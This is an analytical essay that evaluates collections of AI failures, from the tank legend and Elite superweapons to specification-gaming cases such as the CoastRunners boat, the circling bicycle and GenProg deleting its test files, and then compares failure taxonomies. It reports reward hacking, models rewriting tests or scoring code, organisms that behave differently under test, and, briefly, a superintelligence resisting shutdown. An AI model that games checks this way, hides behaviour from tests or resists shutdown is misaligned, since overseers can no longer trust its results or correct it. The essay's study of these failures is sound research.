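No AI had designed or learned anything. Armstrong's post *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* also includes the story, and one of its readers followed the links to Allen's explanation and concluded that this was "just a networking bug". The reader also noticed that players described the strange weapons as random and fairly rare, whereas a program that had learned a winning trick would have used it all the time.

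This information was available before Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote their paper. *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016) shows that a player had copied Allen's explanation to another forum by 1 June, and the web address of the Kotaku article is dated 3 June. The timeline came out in October and still included the superweapons in 2020.

The AI Incident Database also lists this case, as incident 38, *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*. The entry names the same game, company and update, and describes "an AI system that went rogue". It classes the problem as one of specification, meaning the system's behaviour didn't match its designers' true intentions. It rates the severity as negligible, which is fair, since the harm was limited to spaceships in a game and Frontier refunded the players' in-game insurance costs, according to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016).

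The incident has eleven press reports attached. Several repeat the story of an AI making its own weapons, and one is TechRepublic's list of the top ten failures of 2016. But another correctly explains that the game was fetching the wrong data for its weapons. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether its description is right.

### The neural network and the tanks

Just before the timeline, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a "frequently cited example" of a system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the backgrounds of the pictures instead. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks among trees. It correctly classified all the photographs it hadn't been trained on, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks came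 from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The essayist Gwern spent years looking for the source of the tank story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the event probably never happened. Gwern collected dozens of versions, which differ in nearly every detail. Depending on the version, the research took place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network had learned to recognize clouds, shadows, the time of day or a mistake in developing the film. No version includes the name of a researcher or a report that anyone can check.

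Citations for the story tend to go back no further than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI. In a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus, he called it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). In his book of the same year, he presented the story as fact, using nearly the same words but leaving out "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

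Gwern's best candidate for the origin of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles. In a 2013 email, Fredkin said the talk was about fifty years earlier and described a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had ever confirmed this.

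The talk may have concerned work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Their method removed overall brightness from the pictures before classifying them, so it probably couldn't have made the mistake Fredkin suspected. Kanal later recalled that the project went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have kept the researchers from publishing a reply.

Gwern's case is strong, because many people have looked and half a century should have been long enough for a document or a witness to appear. Still, nobody can rule out that such a failure took place inside a secret military project.

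The mistake itself is real. Machine-learning researchers call it dataset bias, meaning that the training examples contain an accidental clue that won't be there, or won't mean the same thing, when people use the system. Gwern gives several documented cases:

- Thomas Dietterich's group trained a program to identify 54 kinds of insect. Student assistants had photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The program was reading the bubbles.
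- In a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs, a program could guess the species from the boat where the picture was taken.
- A program that seemed to tell men from women by the iris of the eye may have been detecting mascara.

Another popular example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers deliberately trained it to do this in 2016, to test whether people would notice the flaw when a tool showed them which parts of an image the program relied on. The next year, a blogger described it as an accidental failure.

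### How many entries survive

The table accepts an entry's own wording where nothing on record contradicts it.

| Year | Entry | What the fuller record adds | Meets the three rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | General Problem Solver | A limit of the program, not a single event | Yes |
| 1982 | Eurisko | It made real discoveries too | Yes |
| 1983 | Nuclear false alarm | A US radar had mistaken the moon for a missile in 1960 | No, not the first |
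| 2010 | Flash Crash | A simple selling program, and a trader manipulating the market | Doubtful |
| 2011 | "Call me an ambulance" | Nothing that changes the case | Yes |
| 2013 | Objects seen in noise | Researchers made the images to fool the networks | No, deliberate |
| 2015 | Automatic email replies | Nothing that changes the case | Yes |
| 2015 | Factory robot | A machine for programmed movements | No, not a failure of intelligence |
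| 2015 | Offensive photo labels | Flickr had a similar problem a month earlier | No, not the first |
| 2015 | Adult content filter | Web filters had missed such material since the 1990s | No, not the first |
| 2016 | Reoffending tool | The maker disputed the finding of bias | Yes |
| 2016 | Game superweapons | A networking bug | No, not a failure of intelligence |
| 2016 | Patrol robot and child | The maker said the child ran into the robot | Doubtful |
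| 2016 | Lost game of Go | Go programs had lost to people for decades | Doubtful |
| 2016 | Fatal car crash | A driver-assistance system, with both drivers at fault | Doubtful |
| 2016 | Tay | Users provoked it on purpose | No, deliberate |

Five of the sixteen entries clearly meet the rules, seven break at least one, and four are doubtful. The five clear cases date from 1959, 1982, 2011, 2015 and 2016, so counting only them removes most of the surge in the timeline's last two years.

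This test is strict, because a failure can be real without being the first of its kind. About a dozen entries would remain if the only requirement were that a system meant to act intelligently got something wrong. That requirement would still exclude the factory robot, the superweapons and probably the Flash Crash.

Most of the errors make AI look more responsible than it was. A one-line description mentions the machine but is too short to include the truck driver, the market manipulator or the programmer whose code had a faulty pointer. Journalists had often shortened the story already, and the list compilers then shortened it further.

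Official accounts can be biased in the opposite direction. Volkswagen blamed human error and Microsoft blamed its users, and both had reasons to. The Soviet investigators tried to blame Petrov when the fault lay in the warning system. Lenat and Allen are more convincing witnesses because each explained exactly how a flaw in his own program worked.

One defence of doubtful cases is that a false story can still illustrate a real mechanism. Neil Fraser, who told the tank story on his website in 1998, wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". He has a point when the story is used to explain dataset bias to beginners.

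Gwern thinks the story is also poor teaching, because students don't learn from it how common or serious the problem is, and may come away expecting AI failures to be funny and easy to spot. The story does more harm when someone offers it as evidence, because an invented case can't show that a failure has happened or help to show how often failures happen. It also makes readers doubt the true cases around it, since anyone who checks the superweapons entry first has good reason to distrust the one on Eurisko. Dietterich's insect case illustrates the same problem as the tank story, and a named researcher has admitted to the mistake.

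## Researchers' collections of specification gaming

Like the story of Dietterich's insects, many of the cases that Armstrong, Lehman and colleagues, and Krakovna gathered can be traced to the people who ran the experiments. Most of them concern specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay for the AI company DeepMind, defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Because these cases largely share one cause, they are more useful as evidence about general AI than the entries on Yampolskiy's timeline, which have many different causes.

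### From a wish to a formula

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the machine does (the revealed specification). Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. It is hard to express all of that mathematically, so the designer writes a formula that gives points for keeping clear of other objects and deducts them for slowness or misplacing the mug. The formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and it contains no penalty for cracking the mug.

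A learning program tries many ways of behaving and shifts towards those that score well. In reinforcement learning, the program acts step by step and its score is called a reward. Programs that breed and mutate solutions score them with a "fitness function". In both cases only the score guides the program, so it shifts towards high-scoring behaviour even when that isn't what the designer wanted.

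In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face, instead of learning the harder task of picking it up and placing it. It is obvious in hindsight that a better formula would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

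A weaker learning algorithm might never have found this trick. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can end up closer to the intended behaviour because it misses the more intricate solutions. They add that researchers who are only testing algorithms need not mind, since the flipped block shows that the algorithm works, though it is a problem for anyone who wants the blocks stacked.

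### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI, which in December 2016 described an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned from those points. It found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, and its boat repeatedly caught fire. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

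Six months earlier, Dario Amodei, who wrote the boat-race post with Jack Clark, had been lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe reward hacking as one of five practical research problems and illustrate it with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans might make more messes to clean up.

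The boat is a real example of the same problem as the robot that makes messes. In both cases the designers reward a step toward a goal, and the machine repeats that step over and over. The 2016 paper also gives general reasons to expect trouble. For example, more complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit, and a measure that usually tracks a goal may stop tracking it when someone optimizes hard for the measure. The second reason is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

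OpenAI drew a limited lesson from the boat. It wrote that designers often can't capture exactly what they want, so they end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies". It added: "Often this works well, but sometimes it leads to undesired or even dangerous actions." The boat is evidence for the second half of that sentence, but it doesn't show how often proxies work well.

The AI Incident Database includes the race as incident 65 and labels its timing "post-deployment", although the boat existed only in a video game.

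### Why the bicycle went in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published an experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach the goal, so a reward for arriving would teach it very little. They therefore added a reward for progress towards the goal, a technique called shaping. They set no penalty for riding away from the goal, so the program learned to ride in circles.

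For example, suppose the goal is 100 metres from the start, and the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer. It rides in a circle ten metres across, from the start to a point 90 metres from the goal and back. It earns ten points on the first half of the lap and loses no points on the second half, even though it ends up back where it started.

| Ride | Points if retreat is free | Points if each metre of retreat costs one |
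|---|---|---|
| One lap | 10 | 0 |
| Ten laps | 100 | 0 |
| Thirty laps | 300 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 100 | 100 |

From the eleventh lap on, circling scores more than arriving. A lap is about 31 metres, so thirty laps cover less than a kilometre. A 150-point bonus for arrival would only delay the problem until the twenty-sixth lap.

Accounts differ on where the agent circled. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* puts it in "tiny circles near the start state", while *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, has it circling the goal. The start seems more likely, because an agent moving in a circle centred on the goal would stay the same distance from it and earn nothing for progress.

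The last column of the table is a simple case of a general rule. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). (Ng later made the remark about overpopulation on Mars.) The designer first gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising it is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

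F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now.

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −100 at the start and −90 at the far side of the circle. With γ = 1, riding to the far side earns −90 − (−100) = 10 points and riding back earns −100 − (−90) = −10, so the lap earns zero in total. When γ = 1, every loop earns zero, whatever its shape and whatever potentials the designer chose, because the agent enters each situation on the loop as often as it leaves it, and each potential is therefore added as often as it is subtracted.

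If γ is less than 1, single laps no longer cancel exactly, but the ride as a whole does. A payment t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, so over T steps the extra rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. The first, the starting potential Φ(s₀), is the same whatever route the agent rides. The last is zero if the agent reaches the goal, where the potential is zero, and shrinks towards zero if it rides for ever. The agent therefore ends up with 100 points of shaping reward whether it goes straight to the goal or circles for ever. The difference is the original reward for arriving, which it gets only by reaching the goal.

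The rule also works for the vibrating soccer player, which earned a reward for every touch of the ball. If γ = 1 and the potential is 1 when the player has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, getting the ball adds a point and losing it subtracts one, so vibrating against the ball earns nothing overall.

The rule guarantees that the extra rewards won't change which behaviour is best, but it doesn't correct a main objective that is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as badly designed shaping, and if OpenAI had also rewarded winning properly, following the rule could have protected that objective. But the agent seems to have learned only from the game's points, in which case there was no sound objective to protect. The upside-down Lego block is the same sort of problem.

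Designers can avoid writing a formula by having people judge the results and training a second program to predict their judgements. However, what the judges approve can still differ from what the designers want. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human judge thought it had succeeded. More feedback can correct such tricks if someone notices them.

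### How the collectors chose their cases

Armstrong's post is the most casual of the three collections. It has half a dozen examples, most of them a sentence or two with a link, and Armstrong added some later. The soccer story had appeared in print as a personal communication to Russell, so readers of the post got it at least third-hand.

Some of the best examples are in the comments. One reader described a program that drew up school timetables and was instructed to minimise students' trips between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user had entered the distances between the rooms but forgotten the cafeteria, so the program treated the cafeteria as zero distance from everywhere. It sent students from one building to the other "through" the cafeteria, which produced a timetable that counted as having no trips. The anecdote is anonymous, but the timetable was for a real school.

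Lehman and colleagues collected examples more systematically. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, chose 32, and made their contributors co-authors of the paper. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Specification gaming and the exploiting of bugs fill two of its four categories. The other two include welcome surprises, such as a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground and did so on its elbows, so the collection isn't purely a list of failures.

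The anecdotes are detailed enough to show what happened when researchers tried to fix a proxy. Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that jump, and first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity got. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw long poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

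Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking each family line in the main environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

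Krakovna's list is a public spreadsheet that began with 30 cases, and anybody can suggest more through a form. Early submissions added 20. Krakovna put the cases into a common format, shortened some of the summaries, and decided which ones fitted. She left out behaviour that was surprising or poor but not clearly a hack. She estimated that this work had taken about ten hours in total. The list had around 60 cases by April 2020. It had passed 70 by 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

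Copies that other people saved show how the list changed. *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the latest from 2021. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a copy of the same list despite its title, has 69, the latest from 2023. It lacks two of the older entries and has nine new ones. The new entries include an image generator that wrote the words "five tigers" instead of drawing the animals, and a drug-design program that scored well with unrealistic molecules.

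Six of the nine new entries concern language models, where the rule about clear hacks is harder to apply. In one clear hack, a model wrote gibberish that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text. But in another entry, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. The list gives the faulty objective as predicting the most likely next word, and by that standard almost any mistake by a language model is specification gaming. Krakovna told AI Impacts that telling gaming from a lack of ability in language models takes a judgement call.

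An older entry has a similar problem. In 2019 a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a language model's reward. The error also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was, so the model wrote fluent obscenities instead of nonsense. Yampolskiy had imagined a similar case in 2015, in which a hacker changes a plus to a minus. However, the model was following the reversed formula and didn't find any loophole.

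Even outside language models, whether a behaviour is a hack or a clever solution can be a matter of taste. The list includes a simulated footballer that faced only a goalkeeper and kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper had to throw it back in, which left the goal open. Some coaches would call that good tactics. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate such behaviour from admirable surprises like move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016.

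### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

Krakovna used the cases to distinguish two problems. In reward gaming, the designers chose the wrong reward and the agent exploits it, as the boat did. In reward tampering, the fault is in how a computer calculates the reward, or the calculation is part of the world the agent can affect.

Her example of tampering was *Q\*bert*, an Atari game in which a character hops between platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player that completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves. For reasons the team couldn't explain, the game then didn't advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked, and the player gained points for as long as it kept moving. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it reset to zero many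 times. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug either.

*Q\*bert* is a debatable example, because the player only made moves that the game allowed and never altered the scoring code. In their 2020 essay, Krakovna and colleagues put exploiting simulator bugs in a separate class and reserved "tampering" for interference with the objective itself, wherever it is stored, such as in a computer's memory or a person's head. A traffic system that nudges its users to prefer destinations that are easy to reach would be tampering in this sense.

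GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving new versions of it, fits this narrower definition better. In one experiment, it scored each version by comparing its output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One version had deleted the text files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that version and all the others.

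In the same discussion of gaming and tampering, Krakovna remarked that there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents of the time weren't capable enough. This was already questionable, because Eurisko's rule H59 had altered the records that determined its own score, and Krakovna's list included GenProg's deletion of files. One could reply that neither program was an agent with any lasting control, and that the deletion was a random change that happened to raise GenProg's score.

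The remark no longer holds on any reading. NIST, the US standards agency, cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which observed models raising their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code". METR observed this in evaluations, but models also do it in training, where their scores shape how they develop. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, quotes working notes that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including a plan to get round a checking function so that it would "always return true". Krakovna's explanation has held up better than the remark, because today's models can write and run code, which often gives them access to the program that scores them.

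### How good is the evidence?

These accounts are generally better evidence than the press stories behind Yampolskiy's timeline. Krcah and Ofria knew what they had asked for, observed the result, and found its cause. Lehman and colleagues call their collection fact-checked. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was predictable after learning it, and ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who missed what now looks obvious.

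Krakovna's list has more mixed sources. The 62-entry copy includes a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors on its back. This story comes from a tweet by way of a Tumblr blog, and the later copy doesn't include it. Another case, in which a program identified images by where they were stored on a hard drive, comes from a reader's comment under a news item about Microsoft's staff rankings.

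Both copies also still include the superweapons of *Elite: Dangerous*, which resulted from a networking bug. The earlier copy quotes the developer's mention of a "networking issue", but the later one has only the claim that the AI exploited a bug to make overpowered weapons, which is further from the truth.

The list also overlaps with the others, and fourteen of its 62 entries are credited to Lehman and colleagues. Seventeen entries come from seven projects, so the list represents fewer than 62 independent experiments. Three of those entries come from one hobbyist's program for playing Nintendo games, and three come from Karl Sims's evolved creatures of 1994.

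All three collectors were looking for surprises. Krakovna attributes part of her list's popularity to its being fun to read, and nobody submits a form to report that a system worked as intended. Dull failures are probably missing too. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treated surprising results as a nuisance, fixed the bug and carried on, so the stories stayed out of the scientific record and survived only as conference jokes. The collections therefore omit a great many failures as well as nearly all the successes, and there is no way to tell from them which omission is larger.

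The collections describe frequency only in general terms. Krcah's motionless towers appeared "occasionally", and GenProg was "often successful". In a 2019 game of hide-and-seek, agents learned "in rare cases" to grab a box and run away with it forever. None of the collections records how many training runs went as planned.

Most of the cases also took place in games and simulations, where a wrong objective does little damage. Rudner and Toner say that the simplest kinds, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, usually become obvious well before anyone puts the system to use. They worry more about slow and subtle cases. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the CVs of past hires. The tool learned to favour applicants who resembled them, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Social media companies train their software to keep users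 engaged, and for some users the most engaging material appears to be extremist. Neither case is among the 69 entries, and a recommendation system's gradual effect on what people watch is harder to show in a funny video than a robot exploiting a bug.

Krakovna and colleagues reasonably answer the complaint about simulations by arguing that those failures happened because the designer assumed something false about the simulator. A designer of a real traffic system could just as easily assume that the road network's software has no security holes. The school timetable case supports their argument, since the program exploited a false assumption about a cafeteria and no simulator was involved.

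The variety of the cases is more persuasive than their number. Between the early 1980s and 2023, the same kind of failure appeared in hand-written rules, evolved creatures, game-playing agents, rewards learned from human judgements, and language models. These methods have little in common except that each optimises a score. This is good evidence that optimising a proxy causes the failure, rather than a quirk of one technique, and some reason to expect the problem in systems nobody has built yet.

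The variety of examples in these collections can't establish whether specification gaming gets worse as systems become more capable. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to, because a better algorithm finds loopholes that a weaker one misses. Testing this would require giving the same flawed objective to weaker and stronger systems and comparing the results, but almost every entry in the collections describes one system on one task. Krakovna told AI Impacts that her view of AI risk is based roughly 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

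## How the failures were classified

Researchers have grouped AI failures by when the mistake happened, what caused it, who was to blame and who got hurt. Krakovna's cases need little sorting, but Yampolskiy's timeline is more varied and includes both a misunderstood request for an ambulance and a false nuclear alarm. Anyone using such a mixed list to learn about general AI has to decide which failures belong together.

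### Learning and performance

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divided AI failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. While learning, they write, a system may pick up "a different, but correlated function", meaning a rule that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Their main example is the tank detector, which probably never existed, but Lehman and colleagues describe a real case. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so the best networks ignored the objects and reversed their last result, which was right every time. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

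Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also count badly designed rewards as learning mistakes. Their examples are the circling bicycle, the soccer player that kept touching the ball, and a program that paused a game to avoid losing. This puts two problems with different fixes under one heading, since a system that learned from an accidental clue needs better data, while one that was rewarded for circling needs a better reward.

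The paper has only one sentence on performance failures, which attributes them to "a number of possible causes", and it refers readers to other papers, including Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. In effect, the category holds any failure that isn't a learning failure. The Soviet warning system's false alarm belongs there because the system didn't learn from examples. Tay learned from Twitter users while it was talking to them, so it could go in either category. Yampolskiy nevertheless kept the division unchanged in the 2020 version for Mind Matters.

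### A list of causes

In the *Foresight* version of the timeline, Yampolskiy added a list of more than a dozen causes. They include unrepresentative training data, too little testing under rare conditions, letting users control what a system learns, and difficulty with ambiguous language. The list is more useful to an engineer because each cause suggests something to fix, but the causes overlap. Tay, for example, let its users influence what it learned, had too little protection against hostile ones, and lacked the common sense needed to interpret what it was repeating.

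For bias, Yampolskiy borrowed a division that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had proposed in 1996:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Amazon's hiring tool learned it from past hiring decisions.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If a flight-booking screen has room for only ten results, it favours the airlines that the sorting rule puts at the top.
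- Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers didn't expect, as when children use a voice assistant built for adults.

### Lehman's four groups

Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into four rough groups after collecting them. The group called "misspecified fitness functions" contains cases where the score didn't measure what the experimenter wanted. In one case, a program designed a lens system that did twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to rule out.

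"Unintended debugging" covers programs that found and exploited a bug in software or hardware. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that brings planes to a stop when they land on an aircraft carrier, and scored them partly on how little force they put on the plane and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the simulator to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded the landing as perfectly gentle.

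The other groups, "exceeded experimenter expectations" and "convergence with biology", don't describe failures. Scott and Yampolskiy still include both when they argue that genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions, "check every category of failure classification". Their examples include a robot arm with a broken gripper that found another way to hold a box, and Tierra, an artificial-life program that produced complex ecosystems on its first successful run, years earlier than expected.

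Some failures could be classified as either misspecified scores or exploited bugs. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his program put all the atoms in the same place. Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified score, though one could equally call it a bug in the physicists' model. The physicists corrected the model, the program found another gap in it, and they ended the collaboration. The distinction hardly matters for learning about general AI, because in both groups a search optimises something other than what the researchers intended.

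### Neumann's computer risks

Failures of ordinary software needed sorting long before anyone listed AI failures. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, edited a newsletter on software engineering. While preparing for a panel on computers and human safety, he went through old issues and listed the most interesting problems in *Computer Disasters* (Neumann, 1983). He kept collecting them for decades.

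*Illustrative Risks to the Public* (Neumann, 2015) marks entries with symbols for their effects and causes. An exclamation mark means that someone died, and an asterisk means a possible danger to life or safety. A capital H stands for deliberate human misuse and a small h for accidental misuse. Another symbol marks cases involving animals, such as a turtle that got tangled in a discarded beacon and set off a Coast Guard search.

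Scott and Yampolskiy started from a table of ten problem sources, ranging from mistakes in a system's requirements to natural causes, that they credit to Neumann's book *Computer-Related Risks* (1995). They found the table too broad because it covers hardware, and too narrow because "software factors need greater elaboration". They also rejected an earlier scheme by Neumann and Donn Parker for classifying computer misuse, since the word "misuse" implies intent and leaves out accidents.

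Their scheme keeps much of Neumann's table in another form. His requirements, design and maintenance problems resemble their stages of a product's life, and his distinction between deliberate and inadvertent misuse resembles their grades of agency. But they never supplied the promised detail on software factors. Their scheme records when a fault entered the software and has no code for the type of fault.

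Reviewing Neumann's book for *Wired*, Garfinkel (1995) complained that it lacked "a comprehensive theory of risks". Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 scheme has more structure. Following the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, they separate three things: what people can observe about a failure, its cause, and its nature. They treat consequences as observable, preventability as part of the failure's nature, and the stage at which the fault arose as both. They classify cause by agency, defined as the degree of human intention, which is closer to blame than to a mechanism.

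### Four dimensions

Scott and Yampolskiy give each failure a string of short codes along four dimensions.

- Consequences can be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and can affect individuals, corporations or communities. Only nine of the eighteen combinations have a code, because some make no sense, such as physical harm to a corporation.
- Agency has four grades. An accidental failure is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a negligent failure is one that somebody could have foreseen but didn't. An intentional failure is deliberate but not malicious, while a malicious one starts with a wish to do harm.
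- Preventability runs from trivially preventable, through preventable with some difficulty and preventable with great difficulty, to unpreventable.
- The stage of introduction is concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning.

Scott and Yampolskiy give a practical reason for recording the stage. Software engineers often say an error costs ten times as much to fix at each stage as at the one before. By that rule, a mistake in the concept that would cost $100 to fix immediately would cost $1 million once the system was in operation. Scott and Yampolskiy added two stages: concept, which covers whether the product was a good idea, and decommissioning, because a superintelligence might resist being switched off.

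Here is how they code three of their cases:

| Case | Consequences | Agency | Preventability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber car kills a pedestrian | Physical, individual (CIP) | Negligent (AN) | Some difficulty (PS) | Testing (LT) |
| Tay becomes racist | Social, community (CYS) | Accidental (AA) | Some difficulty (PS) | Concept or design (LC/LD) |
| Siri calls its user "ambulance" | Physical, individual (CIP) | Accidental (AA) | Some difficulty (PS) | Development (LE) |

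They print the codes without explaining them, but their definitions suggest most of the reasons.

The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Scott and Yampolskiy, the software dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. The harm was physical and fell on an individual. The code "negligent" fits if nobody at Uber thought about what would happen when the car ignored a real alarm. If somebody did and accepted the risk, no code in the scheme fits well, because the failure was neither unforeseen nor deliberate. Preventing it would have been somewhat difficult, presumably because a more cautious setting would have made the ride jerky again. The "testing" code could mean that Uber was still testing the car or that better tests would have exposed the problem.

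Tay's consequences were social and affected a community, because it spread abuse among Twitter users. The fault lay in the concept or the design, since Microsoft chose to let a chatbot learn from strangers. The code for agency, "accidental", is harder to defend. It means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, yet Microsoft admitted to a critical oversight, which sounds negligent, and the users who provoked Tay acted maliciously. Scott and Yampolskiy could have used more than one code, as they did when they classified the 2010 Flash Crash as both accidental and malicious.

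Siri's reply is coded as physical harm, presumably because a person who asks for an ambulance may need one. The fault arose in development, when programmers taught the assistant to treat "call me" as a request for a nickname. The failure is again coded as unforeseeable, although the double meaning of "call me an ambulance" was already well known from a very old joke.

### No measure of severity

Scott and Yampolskiy also mention an accident they describe as fairly benign, in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a container of bear spray. It has the same codes as the Uber death (CIP, AN, PS and LT), so the codes don't reflect how benign it was.

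Scott and Yampolskiy define physical consequences as anything from inconvenience to loss of life, so they give the physical code both to a Siri failure and to the *Terminator* films, in which a machine tries to destroy humanity. They also use "individual" to mean any number of people, from one to everyone alive.

*Terminator* has six other consequence codes, but the number of codes does not indicate severity. The case of a man whom the police wrongly arrested after Apple's systems misidentified him as a thief has five, while the case of the pedestrian who died has one.

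Scott and Yampolskiy chart the severity of future scenarios, such as autonomous weapons and self-replicating machines, but not of the failures that had already happened. They say the chart isn't to scale and is meant to provoke planning. Neumann's symbols would at least distinguish the Uber death from the bear spray incident, although he would use the same exclamation mark for one death as for a million.

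Williams and Yampolskiy later proposed estimating the most damage a system could do by imagining that a human enemy takes control of it and does as much harm as possible. For a Roomba robot vacuum, they estimated about $200 in damage, from knocked-over furniture and the robot being driven down the stairs. They add in a footnote that a similar robot had since tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. If the method can underestimate the harm a vacuum cleaner can do, its estimates for a general AI don't deserve much confidence.

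### What counts as a failure?

Scott and Yampolskiy define a failure as the inability of a system "to perform its expected function", a definition they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They include Chinese software that removes mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre from social media. They acknowledge that the software does what its owners want, but they call it a failure because many Western observers would consider its consequences harmful. They classify it as intentional, trivially preventable and a fault of the concept.

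Censorship that works isn't a failure by their definition, though there are good reasons to object to it and a list of harms from AI should probably include it. The distinction matters for the argument about general AI because a failure is evidence that people can't get machines to do what they want, while working censorship is evidence that they can and that some of them want bad things. If a list counts both together, readers can't tell whether the total supports a worry about losing control of machines or about the people who control them.

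### Would two people choose the same codes?

Scott and Yampolskiy admit to "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in their codes for preventability and agency. The usual way to find out how much is to have two people code the same cases separately and compare the results. Because they will agree on some cases by luck, researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

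Suppose two coders agree about agency in 60% of cases. If each used the four grades equally often, chance alone would produce agreement in 25%. Kappa would then be (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Scott and Yampolskiy report no test of agreement between coders, so the reliability of their codes is unknown.

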